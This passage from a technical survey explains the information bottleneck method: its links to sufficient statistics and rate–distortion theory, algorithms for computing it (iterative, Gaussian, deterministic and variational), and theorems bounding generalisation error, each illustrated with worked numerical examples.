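The point where the curve becomes flat corresponds to a minimal sufficient statistic. When α is set to its maximum, I(X;Y), the constraint requires T to be sufficient for Y, and minimising I(X;T) removes all other information about X. In the example, this groups the inputs into {1,3} and {2,4}. In general, it groups inputs that have the same p(y|x).

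Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck as relaxing this concept by allowing T to be a random function of X and to keep less than all of the information about Y. They argue that exact sufficiency is often too strict to be useful. Outside the exponential families of distributions, for instance, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size.

Suppose symbol 3 in the example gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.9. A sufficient statistic now has to distinguish 1 from 3, which raises the minimum rate from 1 bit to 1.5 bits. The extra half bit adds only about 0.0001 bits of information about Y, so fully distinguishing the two symbols improves the bottleneck objective over merging them only if β is above about 5,000. For any ordinary β, the bottleneck treats them as nearly the same.

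Sufficiency also shows exactly how much rate an encoder wastes. Let S be any sufficient statistic computed from X, such as the odd-or-even bit. The rate then splits into two parts:

I(X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T|S)

Armstrong proves that the second part adds no information about Y. Averaging any encoder's probabilities over all the inputs that share a value of S gives a new encoder with the same I(T;Y) and a rate lower by exactly I(X;T|S). Compressing S instead of X therefore leaves the information curve unchanged, and every optimal encoder depends on X only through S. Harremoës and Tishby had sketched the result for the curve in 2007.

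### Remote source coding and logarithmic loss

Shannon's theorem shows that R(D) is the number of bits a real code needs. The bottleneck originally had no such theorem. Zaidi and colleagues note that intuition about relevance, rather than a well-posed coding problem, seems to have motivated the use of mutual information for both terms. The missing coding problem turned out to be remote source coding, which Dobrushin and Tsybakov had studied in 1962.

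In remote source coding, the encoder has no direct access to the signal that the decoder must estimate. A source produces n independent values of Y, and a noisy channel turns each one into an observation X. The encoder maps the n observations to one of 2^(nR) messages. The decoder estimates the values of Y from that message, and the distortion measures the error in those estimates.

The bottleneck is the case in which the decoder's estimate is a probability distribution q over the values of Y and the distortion is the logarithmic loss, log₂ (1/q(y)). This loss is small for a confident correct forecast and large for a confident wrong one. Its average is the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes the bottleneck as a rate–distortion problem in which a learned classifier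 supplies the distortion.

The equivalence takes three steps, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy set out in detail:

1. Since the encoder sees only x, average the loss over the values of Y that x allows. The result is an ordinary distortion measure between x and q, equal to H(Y|X=x) + D(p(y|x)‖q). The KL divergence appears again, plus a term that no code can reduce.
2. Apply the rate–distortion theorem. The lowest rate is the minimum of I(X;T) over encoders whose average loss is at most D.
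3. Choose the best forecast for each t, which is p(y|t). The average loss is then H(Y|T).

The rate–distortion function for this problem is therefore

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders p(t|x) with H(Y|T) ≤ D

Because H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(T;Y), setting D = H(Y) − α turns this rate–distortion problem into the bottleneck problem. The bottleneck also now fits within standard rate–distortion theory, since the distortion between x and q no longer depends on the encoder. However, the set of possible representatives now includes every probability distribution over Y.

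Because that list is infinite and logarithmic loss has no upper limit, the version of Shannon's theorem that covers only finite lists and bounded distortion does not apply. Armstrong instead uses a theorem from Courtade and Weissman's *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss* (2011), which covers several encoders that each see a different noisy observation. A key step in their proof is that the average logarithmic loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy of the source given the message. They also show that the decoder gains nothing by forecasting the whole block jointly instead of one value at a time.

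In the four-symbol example, a decoder that receives nothing has a loss of 1 bit per symbol. Sending the squared-error grouping at a rate of 1 bit per symbol leaves the loss at 1 bit, while sending the odd-or-even grouping at the same rate lowers it to 0.469 bits, the lowest loss possible at any rate. At a rate of 0.531 bits per symbol, codes for long blocks can bring the loss close to 0.680 bits.

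Wu and Joudeh (2025), in *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems*, show how sharp this limit is by analyzing the probability that the loss on a block exceeds D. With the best codes, this probability shrinks exponentially with the block length when the rate is above R(D), but with any code it approaches 1 exponentially fast when the rate is below R(D). They derive the exact exponent in both cases.

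The same minimum appears in a problem that Wyner, and Ahlswede and Körner, solved in the 1970s. A helper sends a limited description T of X, and a separate transmitter must then convey Y exactly. The transmitter needs H(Y|T) bits per symbol, so each bit of information about Y in T lowers this rate by one bit. In the example, one well-chosen bit from the helper reduces the transmitter's rate from 1 bit to 0.469 bits.

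Remote source coding also makes explicit a choice of loss function that the original formulation left implicit. The KL divergence follows from the bottleneck objective, but that objective corresponds to logarithmic loss on Y. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) treats logarithmic loss as one option among several, and another loss would generally lead to a different optimal code.

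### The choice of Y and the joint distribution

The bottleneck assumes that someone has chosen Y in advance. In the example, if Y had depended on whether X was in the lower or upper half, the best one-bit code would have been {1,2} and {3,4}, the same as under squared error. So the user still has to make the choice of features that Tishby and colleagues complained about, but makes it by choosing a target instead of a distortion function. This helps when labelled examples are easier to obtain than a distortion formula, as with recordings and transcripts. But a representation built for one target may be useless for another.

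The method also assumes that the joint distribution p(x,y) is known. Tishby and colleagues left estimating it from a sample to learning theory. An estimate from a small sample can be far from the true distribution. Suppose a learner sees each of the four symbols once, with one label each. There is a 29% chance that exactly one symbol appears with its less likely label. If that symbol is 3, the sample pairs 1 with Y = 1 and the other three symbols with Y = 0. Treating the sample as the true distribution, the learner would choose the groups {1} and {2,3,4} and calculate that they hold 0.811 bits about Y, but on new data they hold 0.172 bits.

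## Computing a bottleneck representation

The self-consistent equations describe an optimal encoder but don't give a direct way to compute it, because each of p(t|x), p(t) and p(y|t) depends on the others. When the variables are discrete and p(x,y) is known, an iterative algorithm can solve the equations. For Gaussian variables, the problem has an exact solution. For images and other complicated inputs, researchers train neural networks on an approximate objective.

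### The iterative algorithm

Tishby and colleagues solved the equations in rotation. The algorithm takes p(x,y), a value of β and a fixed number of representations. It starts from an arbitrary encoder, computes the p(t) and p(y|t) that this encoder implies, and then repeats three steps:

1. Update the encoder p(t|x) with the exponential formula, using the current p(t) and p(y|t).
2. Update p(t), the frequency of each representation, to match the new encoder.
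3. Update the forecasts p(y|t) in the same way.

Without the forecast update, this would be the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with a fixed distortion measure.

In the four-symbol example with β = 2, suppose the starting encoder puts each symbol in the wrong group 40% of the time. The probability that Y = 1 is then 0.58 given one representation and 0.42 given the other. This small difference favours the right group, so the next encoder has an error rate of 37.4%. The rate falls to 21.6% after five passes and 7.1% after ten, and approaches the optimal encoder's 5.4%.

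The proof of convergence treats the three distributions as if they could vary independently, and considers the quantity

F = Σ p(x) D(p(t|x)‖p(t)) + β × (average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)))

Each step minimises F over one distribution while holding the other two fixed, so F never increases. F also cannot fall below zero, so its values must converge. But F is convex in each distribution separately, not in all three together, so changing the encoder and the forecasts at the same time might lower F even when changing either one alone would not.

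For example, suppose X is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.55 or 0.1 respectively. Only two representations are allowed, and β is 20. If the algorithm starts from the groups {1} and {2,3}, their forecast probabilities that Y = 1 are 0.9 and 0.325. Input 2 has a divergence of 0.406 nats from the first forecast and 0.107 nats from the second, so it stays with input 3, and the algorithm stops almost exactly where it began. This grouping loses 0.119 bits of information about Y, while the groups {1,2} and {3} have the same rate and lose only 0.078 bits. The algorithm can't reach the better grouping from this start because input 2 would move only if the forecasts changed, which would require an input to move first.

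How often the starting point matters depends on the problem. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, acknowledge that it could affect the result but say this did not seem to happen in practice. They allowed as many representations as inputs, which gives the algorithm more ways to escape a poor solution than the two representations in this example. A simple precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective.

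### Annealing and critical values of β

The algorithm also shows why an encoder retains information only above a critical β. Suppose the encoder in the four-symbol example picks the right group with a probability of 50% plus a small amount δ. While δ is small, each pass of the algorithm multiplies it by about 0.64β. If β is below 1/0.64 = 1.5625, δ shrinks towards zero. If β is above that value, δ grows until the encoder reaches its optimal error rate. This is the threshold found earlier from the slope of the information curve. Convergence is slow near the threshold. At β = 1.6, a small δ grows by only 2.4% per pass and takes about 29 passes to double.

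Tishby and colleagues suggested deterministic annealing as a way to use these thresholds. The user starts with β so low that all representations give the same forecast, then raises it in small steps, beginning each run from the previous solution. Each run needs a slight random change to the encoder, because identical representations would otherwise stay identical. When β passes a critical value, one representation splits into two with different forecasts. Tishby and colleagues call this split a second-order phase transition, meaning that the new distinction starts at zero strength and grows continuously.

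A problem can have several critical values. Suppose X and Y each consist of two independent bits. The first bit of X matches the first bit of Y 90% of the time, and the second bits match 80% of the time. The threshold is 1/0.8² = 1.56 for the more reliable bit and 1/0.6² = 2.78 for the less reliable one. For any β between these values, the optimal encoder records only the more reliable bit. So annealing adds distinctions in order of how much information about Y they provide per bit of rate.

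Annealing makes a poor local optimum less likely but does not rule one out. It also cannot trace the information curve when Y is an exact function of X, the case that *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* analyses.

### How many representations to allow

The user must start with a generous number of representations, because the algorithm can reduce that number but never increase it. Once p(t) reaches zero for a representation t, the encoder update multiplies by zero, so no input can be assigned to t again.

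A classical bound limits the number of representations needed for the exact information curve to one more than the number of inputs. This bound is no help if X ranges over all possible images. Hirche and Winter (2020), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, show that a number depending only on Y is enough for an approximation. They choose a list of forecasts so that every p(y|x) is within ε of at least one of them in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Merging inputs close to the same forecast then changes the attainable I(T;Y) by at most an explicit amount.

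With |Y| possible labels, a list of (2/ε)^|Y| forecasts is always long enough. For two labels and ε = 0.01, this gives 40,000 representations and a loss of at most 0.16 bits. The formula is very loose here, since 50 evenly spaced probabilities would also be within 0.01 of every forecast. For ten labels, it gives about 10²³ representations. So the number of representations need not grow with the number of inputs, but the formula seldom gives a usable figure. The exception is when every input has one certain label, because only |Y| different forecasts then occur and merging inputs with the same label loses nothing.

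Fixing the list of forecasts in advance would also avoid local optima, because it turns the bottleneck into an ordinary rate–distortion problem. If Y is binary, a user could fix 50 forecasts and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the global optimum for that list. If Y has many possible labels, a list that is fine enough would be too long.

### Gaussian variables

For continuous variables, the iterative algorithm would have to update whole functions and is usually impractical. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, found the exact solution when X and Y are jointly Gaussian vectors. In that case a Gaussian T is optimal, so the encoder has the form

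T = AX + ξ

where A is a matrix and ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The noise can have unit variance in every direction, because rescaling A has the same effect as changing the noise.

We still have to choose the rows of A. Let Σₓ be the covariance matrix of X, and let Σₓ|ᵧ be the covariance that remains once Y is known. Chechik and colleagues proved that the rows are multiples of the left eigenvectors vᵢ of the normalised matrix Σₓ|ᵧΣₓ⁻¹. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the fraction of the variance of X in direction vᵢ that Y leaves unexplained, so the directions with the smallest eigenvalues are the most informative about Y.

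How much weight each direction gets follows from a short calculation. Let rᵢ be the variance of X in direction vᵢ, let wᵢ be the weight on that direction, and let s = wᵢ²rᵢ be the resulting ratio of signal to noise. In nats, the direction contributes

I(X;T) = ½ ln(1 + s), I(T;Y) = ½ ln(1 + s) − ½ ln(1 + λᵢs)

Setting the derivative of I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) with respect to s to zero gives λᵢs = β(1 − λᵢ) − 1. The weight is therefore

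wᵢ = √[(β(1 − λᵢ) − 1) / (λᵢrᵢ)], if β is above 1/(1 − λᵢ)

and zero otherwise. When Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate this solution, they omit the square root.

Chechik and colleagues illustrate the solution with eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The four directions switch on at β = 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. Their formulas give these points on the information curve:

| β | Directions in use | Rate I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
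|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.97 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.88 | 2.35 |
| Approaching infinity | 4 | Infinite | 2.49 |

The number of directions jumps at each threshold, but both information measures change smoothly, because each new direction enters with a weight of zero.

Reverse water-filling also drops directions as the rate falls, but it ranks them by variance, whereas the Gaussian bottleneck ranks them by how well Y explains them. Rescaling X does not change the bottleneck's ranking. In the earlier example with component variances of 16, 4 and 1, where Y depended only on the component with variance 1, the other two components have eigenvalues of 1. Their thresholds are therefore infinite, and the bottleneck never assigns bits to them.

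The same directions appear in canonical correlation analysis, a method from the 1930s for finding linear relations between two sets of variables. It usually weights each direction by its correlation, √(1 − λᵢ), whatever the available rate. With the eigenvalues above, this gives the best direction 1.3 times the weight of the next. At β = 3.33, the bottleneck gives it 3.9 times the weight, if the two directions have the same variance. Chechik and colleagues suggest that this difference matters for sensors that can transmit only a few bits.

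They also adapted the iterative algorithm to this case. If the encoder is Gaussian, each update produces another Gaussian encoder, so the algorithm only needs to update A and the noise covariance. In a four-dimensional test, it reached the correct weights within 20 steps from each of ten random starting points.

### The deterministic bottleneck

The encoders so far are random, but someone sorting customers or documents into clusters usually wants each item in exactly one. Strouse and Schwab therefore replaced the rate with the entropy of the representation:

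minimise H(T) − βI(T;Y)

Since I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), the ordinary bottleneck subtracts the encoder's noise, H(T|X), from the cost of the representation. The deterministic bottleneck gives no such credit. To solve it, Strouse and Schwab considered a family of objectives, H(T) − cH(T|X) − βI(T;Y), in which c = 1 gives the ordinary bottleneck. The optimal encoder for each c is proportional to

exp{[ln p(t) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))] / c}

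As c approaches zero, all the probability moves to the representation with the largest value inside the square brackets, so the rule assigns each input to one cluster. The KL divergence favours clusters whose forecast is similar to the input's, and the term ln p(t) favours clusters that are already large, which tends to reduce the number of clusters. The algorithm alternates between this rule and the usual updates of p(t) and p(y|t). The result generally differs from that of running the ordinary algorithm to the end and then rounding its encoder.

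In the four-symbol example, the noiseless grouping has H(T) = 1 bit and I(T;Y) = 0.531 bits, so it beats ignoring the input only when β is above 1/0.531 ≈ 1.88. When β is between 1.56 and 1.88, the ordinary bottleneck keeps a little information through a noisy encoder, while the deterministic bottleneck keeps none.

On synthetic data, Strouse and Schwab found that the ordinary and deterministic methods scored about equally on the ordinary objective, but the deterministic method did much better on its own objective and ran considerably faster. They argued that H(T) measures how much storage a representation needs.

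Marzen (2024), in *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, disputes that the deterministic bottleneck is a theory of lossy compression. Shannon's limit for long blocks involves I(X;T), and no corresponding theorem shows that minimising H(T) brings a code closer to the limit. The best codes are deterministic, but they usually encode long blocks of inputs together, and the deterministic bottleneck has no block length. Marzen considers the method useful for clustering and proposes, but does not test, an objective that includes block length.

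The disagreement is mostly about which codes to compare. A system that assigns inputs to clusters one at a time and then losslessly compresses the sequence of labels needs H(T) bits per input. H(T) is therefore a reasonable measure of rate for that system, though not the lowest rate that any system could achieve.

Searching over β also misses some deterministic solutions. In the four-symbol example, suppose H(T) can be at most 0.9 bits. The best clustering separates one symbol from the other three, with H(T) = 0.811 bits, and keeps 0.172 bits of information about Y. But no value of β selects it, because for every β either the equal grouping or a single cluster has a lower weighted objective. The ordinary information curve has no such gaps because a random encoder can mix two other encoders.

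Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, found that most of the optimal clusterings lie in such gaps. They limit H(T) directly instead of using β. Their algorithm starts with every input in its own cluster and tries merging pairs, recording every clustering that no other beats on both entropy and information. It is more likely to continue from clusterings close to the best found so far. This makes the search manageable, but the result only approximates the full set of optimal clusterings.

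### The variational bottleneck

For images, nobody can list all the inputs or write down p(y|x). Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the two information terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise using only examples. They maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T), where β multiplies the compression term, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used above.

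The bound on I(T;Y) uses a decoder q(y|t), a network that forecasts Y from T. As explained earlier, a wrong forecast never has a lower average loss than the correct one, p(y|t). Therefore

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t)

The gap is the average divergence D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). Because H(Y) does not depend on the encoder, raising this lower bound is equivalent to minimising the usual cross-entropy loss.

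The exact I(X;T) depends on p(t), which would require averaging the encoder over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues substitute a simple distribution r(t), such as a standard Gaussian:

I(X;T) ≤ average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t))

The gap is D(p(t)‖r(t)), by the same identity that justifies the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Combining the two bounds gives a loss to minimise over the training examples:

average of [−log q(y|t) + β D(p(t|x)‖r(t))]

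A low value of this loss guarantees that the encoder is good for the distribution being averaged over. A high value is harder to interpret, because a poor decoder or a poor choice of r(t) can also raise the loss.

The encoder has to be noisy, since a noiseless continuous representation would make the compression term infinite. For each input, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every component of T, and then computes T = μ + σ × noise, where the noise comes from a standard Gaussian. Because the noise does not depend on the network's parameters, ordinary gradient descent can adjust μ and σ. If r(t) is a standard Gaussian, each component costs

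½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL penalty and carries no information about the input. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. An ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test images, and one trained with dropout, which randomly disables units during training, misclassified 1.34%. The variational bottleneck with 256 components and β = 0.001 reduced the error to 1.13%. The best published result they cite for a similar network with another regularisation method was 1.17%. They noted that none of these results was state of the art even then, and that they would need many more experiments to show that theirs was the best regulariser.

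The results varied with β as the theory suggests. When β was very small, the encoder became almost noiseless and the network overfitted. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rose sharply, which Alemi and colleagues attribute to the representation holding less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;T) was roughly 10 to 100 bits, so even the most successful networks may have kept far more information than the label required, although the true rate could be well below the bound.

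They also reported that these networks were more robust than ordinary ones to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier go wrong. They attributed this to the encoder mapping each image to a distribution over representations instead of a single point, so that the noise tends to mask a small change to the image.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

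A single standard Gaussian r(t) penalises the encoder for placing different classes in different regions, although a classifier needs it to do so. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck avoids this by penalising only the information about X that Y does not account for. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) gives its objective as

minimise I(X;T|Y) − γI(T;Y)

with γ = 1 in the first version. Because T depends on Y only through X, I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y). Substituting this into the objective gives I(X;T) − (1 + γ)I(T;Y), which is the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1 + γ. The two methods therefore have the same exact solutions.

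They differ once neural networks replace the exact quantities. The conditional method uses the bound

I(X;T|Y) ≤ average of D(p(t|x)‖q(t|y))

where q(t|y) is a learned distribution for each class. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version in which networks implement the encoder, the decoder and q(t|y). Suppose ten equally common classes each have their own cloud of representations, and every image of a class maps to the same cloud. The penalty can then be zero, while T still identifies the class. The ordinary compression term for the same encoder would be at least 3.3 bits.

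Fischer reported better results than Alemi and colleagues did. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* suggests that this may be because Fischer did not force the overall distribution of T to be a standard Gaussian, which allowed more flexibility. The underlying objective is the same, so the improvement would then come from tighter approximations.

### One encoder for every β

A network trained with the variational loss works for only one value of β, so tracing a curve requires training many networks. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) ask how much of the encoder has to change with β. In the Gaussian solution, the directions vᵢ are the same for every β, and only their weights change. Tavakoli and Bose extend this idea by splitting the encoder into a representation F(X), trained once without a compression term, and a small compressor trained for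 each β.

Whether this loses anything depends on the deficit

ε = I(X;Y) − I(F(X);Y)

If F(X) is a sufficient statistic, the deficit is zero and the right compressor can reach the optimum at every β. Armstrong's result that compressing a sufficient statistic leaves the information curve unchanged already implied this. Tavakoli and Bose add that, for a finite set of inputs, only a sufficient F(X) works for every β. They measure the loss on the objective H(Y|T) + I(X;T)/β, and show that its largest value over all β is at least ε and, with K labels, at most

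τ ln(K − 1) + h(τ), where τ = √(ε/2)

Here h(τ) is the entropy in nats of a coin that lands heads with probability τ, and the formula holds for τ up to 1 − 1/K. With ten labels, a deficit of 0.009 nats allows a loss of up to 0.39 nats, so the guarantee is weak unless F(X) is almost exactly sufficient.

The compressor also has to be flexible enough. Tavakoli and Bose give an example equivalent to the four-symbol one, where the odd-or-even bit is sufficient. Flipping that bit at random with the right probability is optimal. Adding Gaussian noise to it is strictly worse for every β above 1.56, even at the best noise level.

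Their experiments used four sets of small images (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10) and eight values of β from 2 to 200. They trained a classifier on each set, froze it, and used its ten output probabilities as F(X). They compared this method with a separate variational bottleneck trained from scratch for each β, and with a single variational network that received β as an input. The table shows averages over the four sets and all eight values of β:

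| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy, nats | Variational objective, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen representation with a compressor per β | 65.6% | 1.171 | 1.487 |
| Separate network per β | 57.3% | 1.181 | 1.414 |
| Single network that receives β | 60.9% | 1.123 | 1.413 |

The frozen representation required about an eighth of the estimated computation of separate networks and about half the training time. It was more accurate than they were by only 1.6 percentage points at β = 200 but by about 20 points at β = 2, where many of the separate networks collapsed and ignored their input. If each image had one certain label, the critical β would be 1, so an exact bottleneck would not collapse at β = 2. The collapse therefore probably results from the approximate objective or its training.

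The frozen representation did worst on the objective that all three methods were meant to minimise. It also had a higher cross-entropy than the separate networks when compression was weak, and its predicted probabilities were less reliable. Part of its accuracy advantage arose because the same β gave different rates, and the frozen method kept more information under strong compression. When Tavakoli and Bose compared the two at equal measured rates above about 3 nats, the separate networks had the lower cross-entropy.

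## How compression bounds generalisation error

The neural methods in the previous section minimise the average loss on the training examples, but a useful model must also have low loss on new data. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Several theorems bound this gap by an amount of information, so a model that keeps less information has a lower upper bound on its gap. The theorems differ in which information they use, and two different quantities are called "compression".

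The rate I(X;T) is the information that the representation T keeps about a fresh input X after training. I(S;W) is the information that the learned weights W keep about the training set S, which consists of n independent input-label pairs. I(encoder;S) is the same quantity for the encoder alone. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, distinguish compressing information about the input from compressing information about the training set, calling them "compressed input" and "compressed model" respectively.

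Either quantity can be small while the other is large. An encoder chosen before anyone collects the data contains no information about S, even if it copies every input exactly, but a program that has memorised thousands of training labels contains a lot, even if it outputs only one bit per input.

### Estimating the bottleneck from a sample

In practice, users of the bottleneck method estimate p(x,y) from how often each pair occurs in a sample. *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) bounds the error this introduces.

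Their simplest theorem covers an encoder fixed before anyone sees the sample. With |T| possible representations, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate of I(T;Y) is within

(3|T| + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n)

nats of the true value, plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n. The number of possible inputs does not appear, so the method can assess a simple representation of a very complicated X. The constants are large, however. With two representations, two labels, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.57 nats, while I(T;Y) can be at most 0.69 nats. A million examples would reduce the possible error to 0.16 nats.

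If the user chooses the encoder using the sample, the bound grows with √(|T||X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This can still be much better than estimating the whole joint distribution when Y has many values, as when X is a document and Y is a word in it. But the sample must be larger than the set of possible inputs.

Shamir and colleagues also derived a version whose leading term is proportional to √(|T| I(X;T)) ln n / √n, and offered it as a justification for penalising the rate. The constant of proportionality depends on p(x), and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that it is larger than 1 divided by the probability of the rarest input. Twenty binary features have about a million possible combinations. If these are equally likely, the constant is above a million, and a useful guarantee requires more than a trillion examples. With that many examples, the learner has probably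 seen every possible input many times, so there are no unseen inputs to generalise to.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied these results to neural networks. They started from a bound of order K|Y|/√n on the error in I(T;Y), for K representations and |Y| labels. They replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of groups that T distinguishes. The worst-case error is very large for the raw input and falls as the layers discard information, so they concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization".

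The argument does not show that compression is necessary for generalisation, because the error can be small even when the upper bound is large. The bound also omits the number of possible inputs, as does the theorem for an encoder fixed in advance, but a network learns its encoder from the sample. Whether the layers of trained networks discard information is a separate, empirical question.

### The conjectured bound

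Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a more explicit bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The bound comes from counting classifiers. If T sorts inputs into 2^I(X;T) groups, and each group gets one of two labels, there are 2^(2^I(X;T)) possible classifiers. For k classifiers fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard result bounds the generalisation gap by √((ln k + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)). Here ln k is 2^I(X;T) ln 2, which is less than 2^I(X;T).

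With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the conjectured bound is about 0.10 at 10 bits. Each further bit requires roughly twice as many examples for the same guarantee. Above 16.6 bits the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative; at 20 bits it is 3.2. The best variational networks for handwritten digits in the previous section had estimated rates of roughly 10 to 100 bits, mostly above the 16.6-bit threshold.

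The count of groups is also unreliable. It comes from coding long blocks of inputs together, while a classifier has to label each input separately. In an example adapted from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, one input occurs 99% of the time and about 2^92 others share the remaining 1% equally. A coin toss has fixed the label of each rare input. The entropy of X is 1 bit, so a representation that copies X has a rate of 1 bit. A classifier trained on a million examples can memorise the roughly 10,000 rare inputs among them. Nearly all the rare inputs in later data will be new, and the classifier will mislabel half of them. The gap is therefore about 0.005, three times the conjectured bound of 0.0017.

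Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a weaker result for two labels and a representation that does not depend on the training set. If the representation has entropy H, a gap of at most ε is guaranteed, with probability 1 − δ, by a sample of

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. Lower entropy does reduce this number exponentially, as Tishby had suggested, but the division by ε in the exponent makes it enormous. For H = 2 bits and ε = 0.01, the formula gives more than 2^1200 examples. Some of this is unavoidable, because they also construct distributions that require about 2^((H − 1)/ε) examples, or 2^100 in this case.

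### An encoder that memorises its training set

When the encoder learns from the labels, a low rate does not guarantee a small generalisation error. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show this with an encoder that memorises the training set. Suppose two labels are equally common, each input determines its label, and inputs almost never repeat. The encoder outputs the stored label for each training input and 0 for every other input.

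Since T has only two values, I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. The training error is zero, but nearly every new input gets a 0, which is wrong half the time, so the generalisation gap is about 0.5. With 50,000 examples, the conjectured bound for 1 bit is 0.0075, far below the actual gap.

On the training sample, this encoder is an ideal bottleneck solution because it keeps the full bit of information about Y at a rate of 1 bit, the lowest possible. An algorithm that optimises the estimated bottleneck objective can therefore select it. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that a generalisation guarantee needs a further restriction on the encoder, and suggest learning compressed features from unlabelled data as one direction.

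The other measure of compression, I(encoder;S), does reveal the problem. It grows at least in proportion to n because the encoder's rule lists every training input with label 1.

### Adding the encoder's information about the training set

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that includes both quantities. They also replaced the rate with what they call the superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), which is the part of the rate that the label does not account for. The conditional entropy bottleneck penalises the same quantity. In the four-symbol example, the noiseless odd-or-even grouping has a rate of 1 bit, made up of 0.531 bits about Y and 0.469 superfluous bits. Copying the symbol exactly adds another bit, all of it superfluous.

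If the encoder does not depend on S, the gap is at most of order

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n)

leaving out logarithmic and other factors. This case covers an encoder trained on one dataset and then frozen while a classifier learns from another. The proof has three steps:

1. Separate the typical values of T from the rest. The rest have a total probability of about 1/√n, so they add at most about that much to the gap.
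2. Count the typical values. There are about 2^I(X;T|Y) of them for a given label.
3. Compare how often each typical value occurs in the sample with its true probability. A result about such counts limits the effect on the loss to about √(ln(number of values)/n), and the logarithm turns the exponential into I(X;T|Y).

Kawaguchi and colleagues present the change from exponential to linear dependence as a major improvement on the conjecture. But the linear dependence describes how the gap shrinks for a given problem as n goes to infinity, and the omitted factors can be large at a realistic n. Suppose X has 2^20 equally likely values, each labelled by a coin toss, and the encoder copies X. After 50,000 examples, a classifier that memorises has seen fewer than 5% of the inputs, so its gap is about 0.48. The superfluous information is 19 bits, which gives √(19 ln 2 / 50,000) = 0.016. The omitted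 factors must raise this figure about thirtyfold for the theorem to hold here.

For an encoder that learns from S, the leading term becomes

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n)

To prove this, Kawaguchi and colleagues list the roughly 2^I(encoder;S) encoders that training is likely to produce and apply the fixed-encoder theorem to all of them at once. A longer list makes it more likely that some encoder fits the sample by luck, so the logarithm of the list's length is added to the bound. In the memorising example, I(encoder;S)/n does not shrink as n grows, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

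The theorem gives a bound for every layer of a network, and the layer with the lowest bound gives the best guarantee. Later layers usually keep less superfluous information about the input, but the encoder leading up to them has more weights and can hold more information about S. Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that controlling these terms is one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way".

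They tested how well estimates of the two terms predict the gap. They trained 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes, holding one estimate of I(X;T) roughly constant during training. A second estimate of I(X;T) had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the gap in loss. The correlation was 0.02 for the encoder's information about S, I(encoder;S), and 0.41 for the sum of I(encoder;S) and the superfluous information.

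They also trained 540 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, weight decay and batch size. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

| Estimated quantity | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
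| Superfluous information, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Superfluous information, lowest value of any layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information about S in the whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Superfluous information plus I(encoder;S), lowest value of any layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

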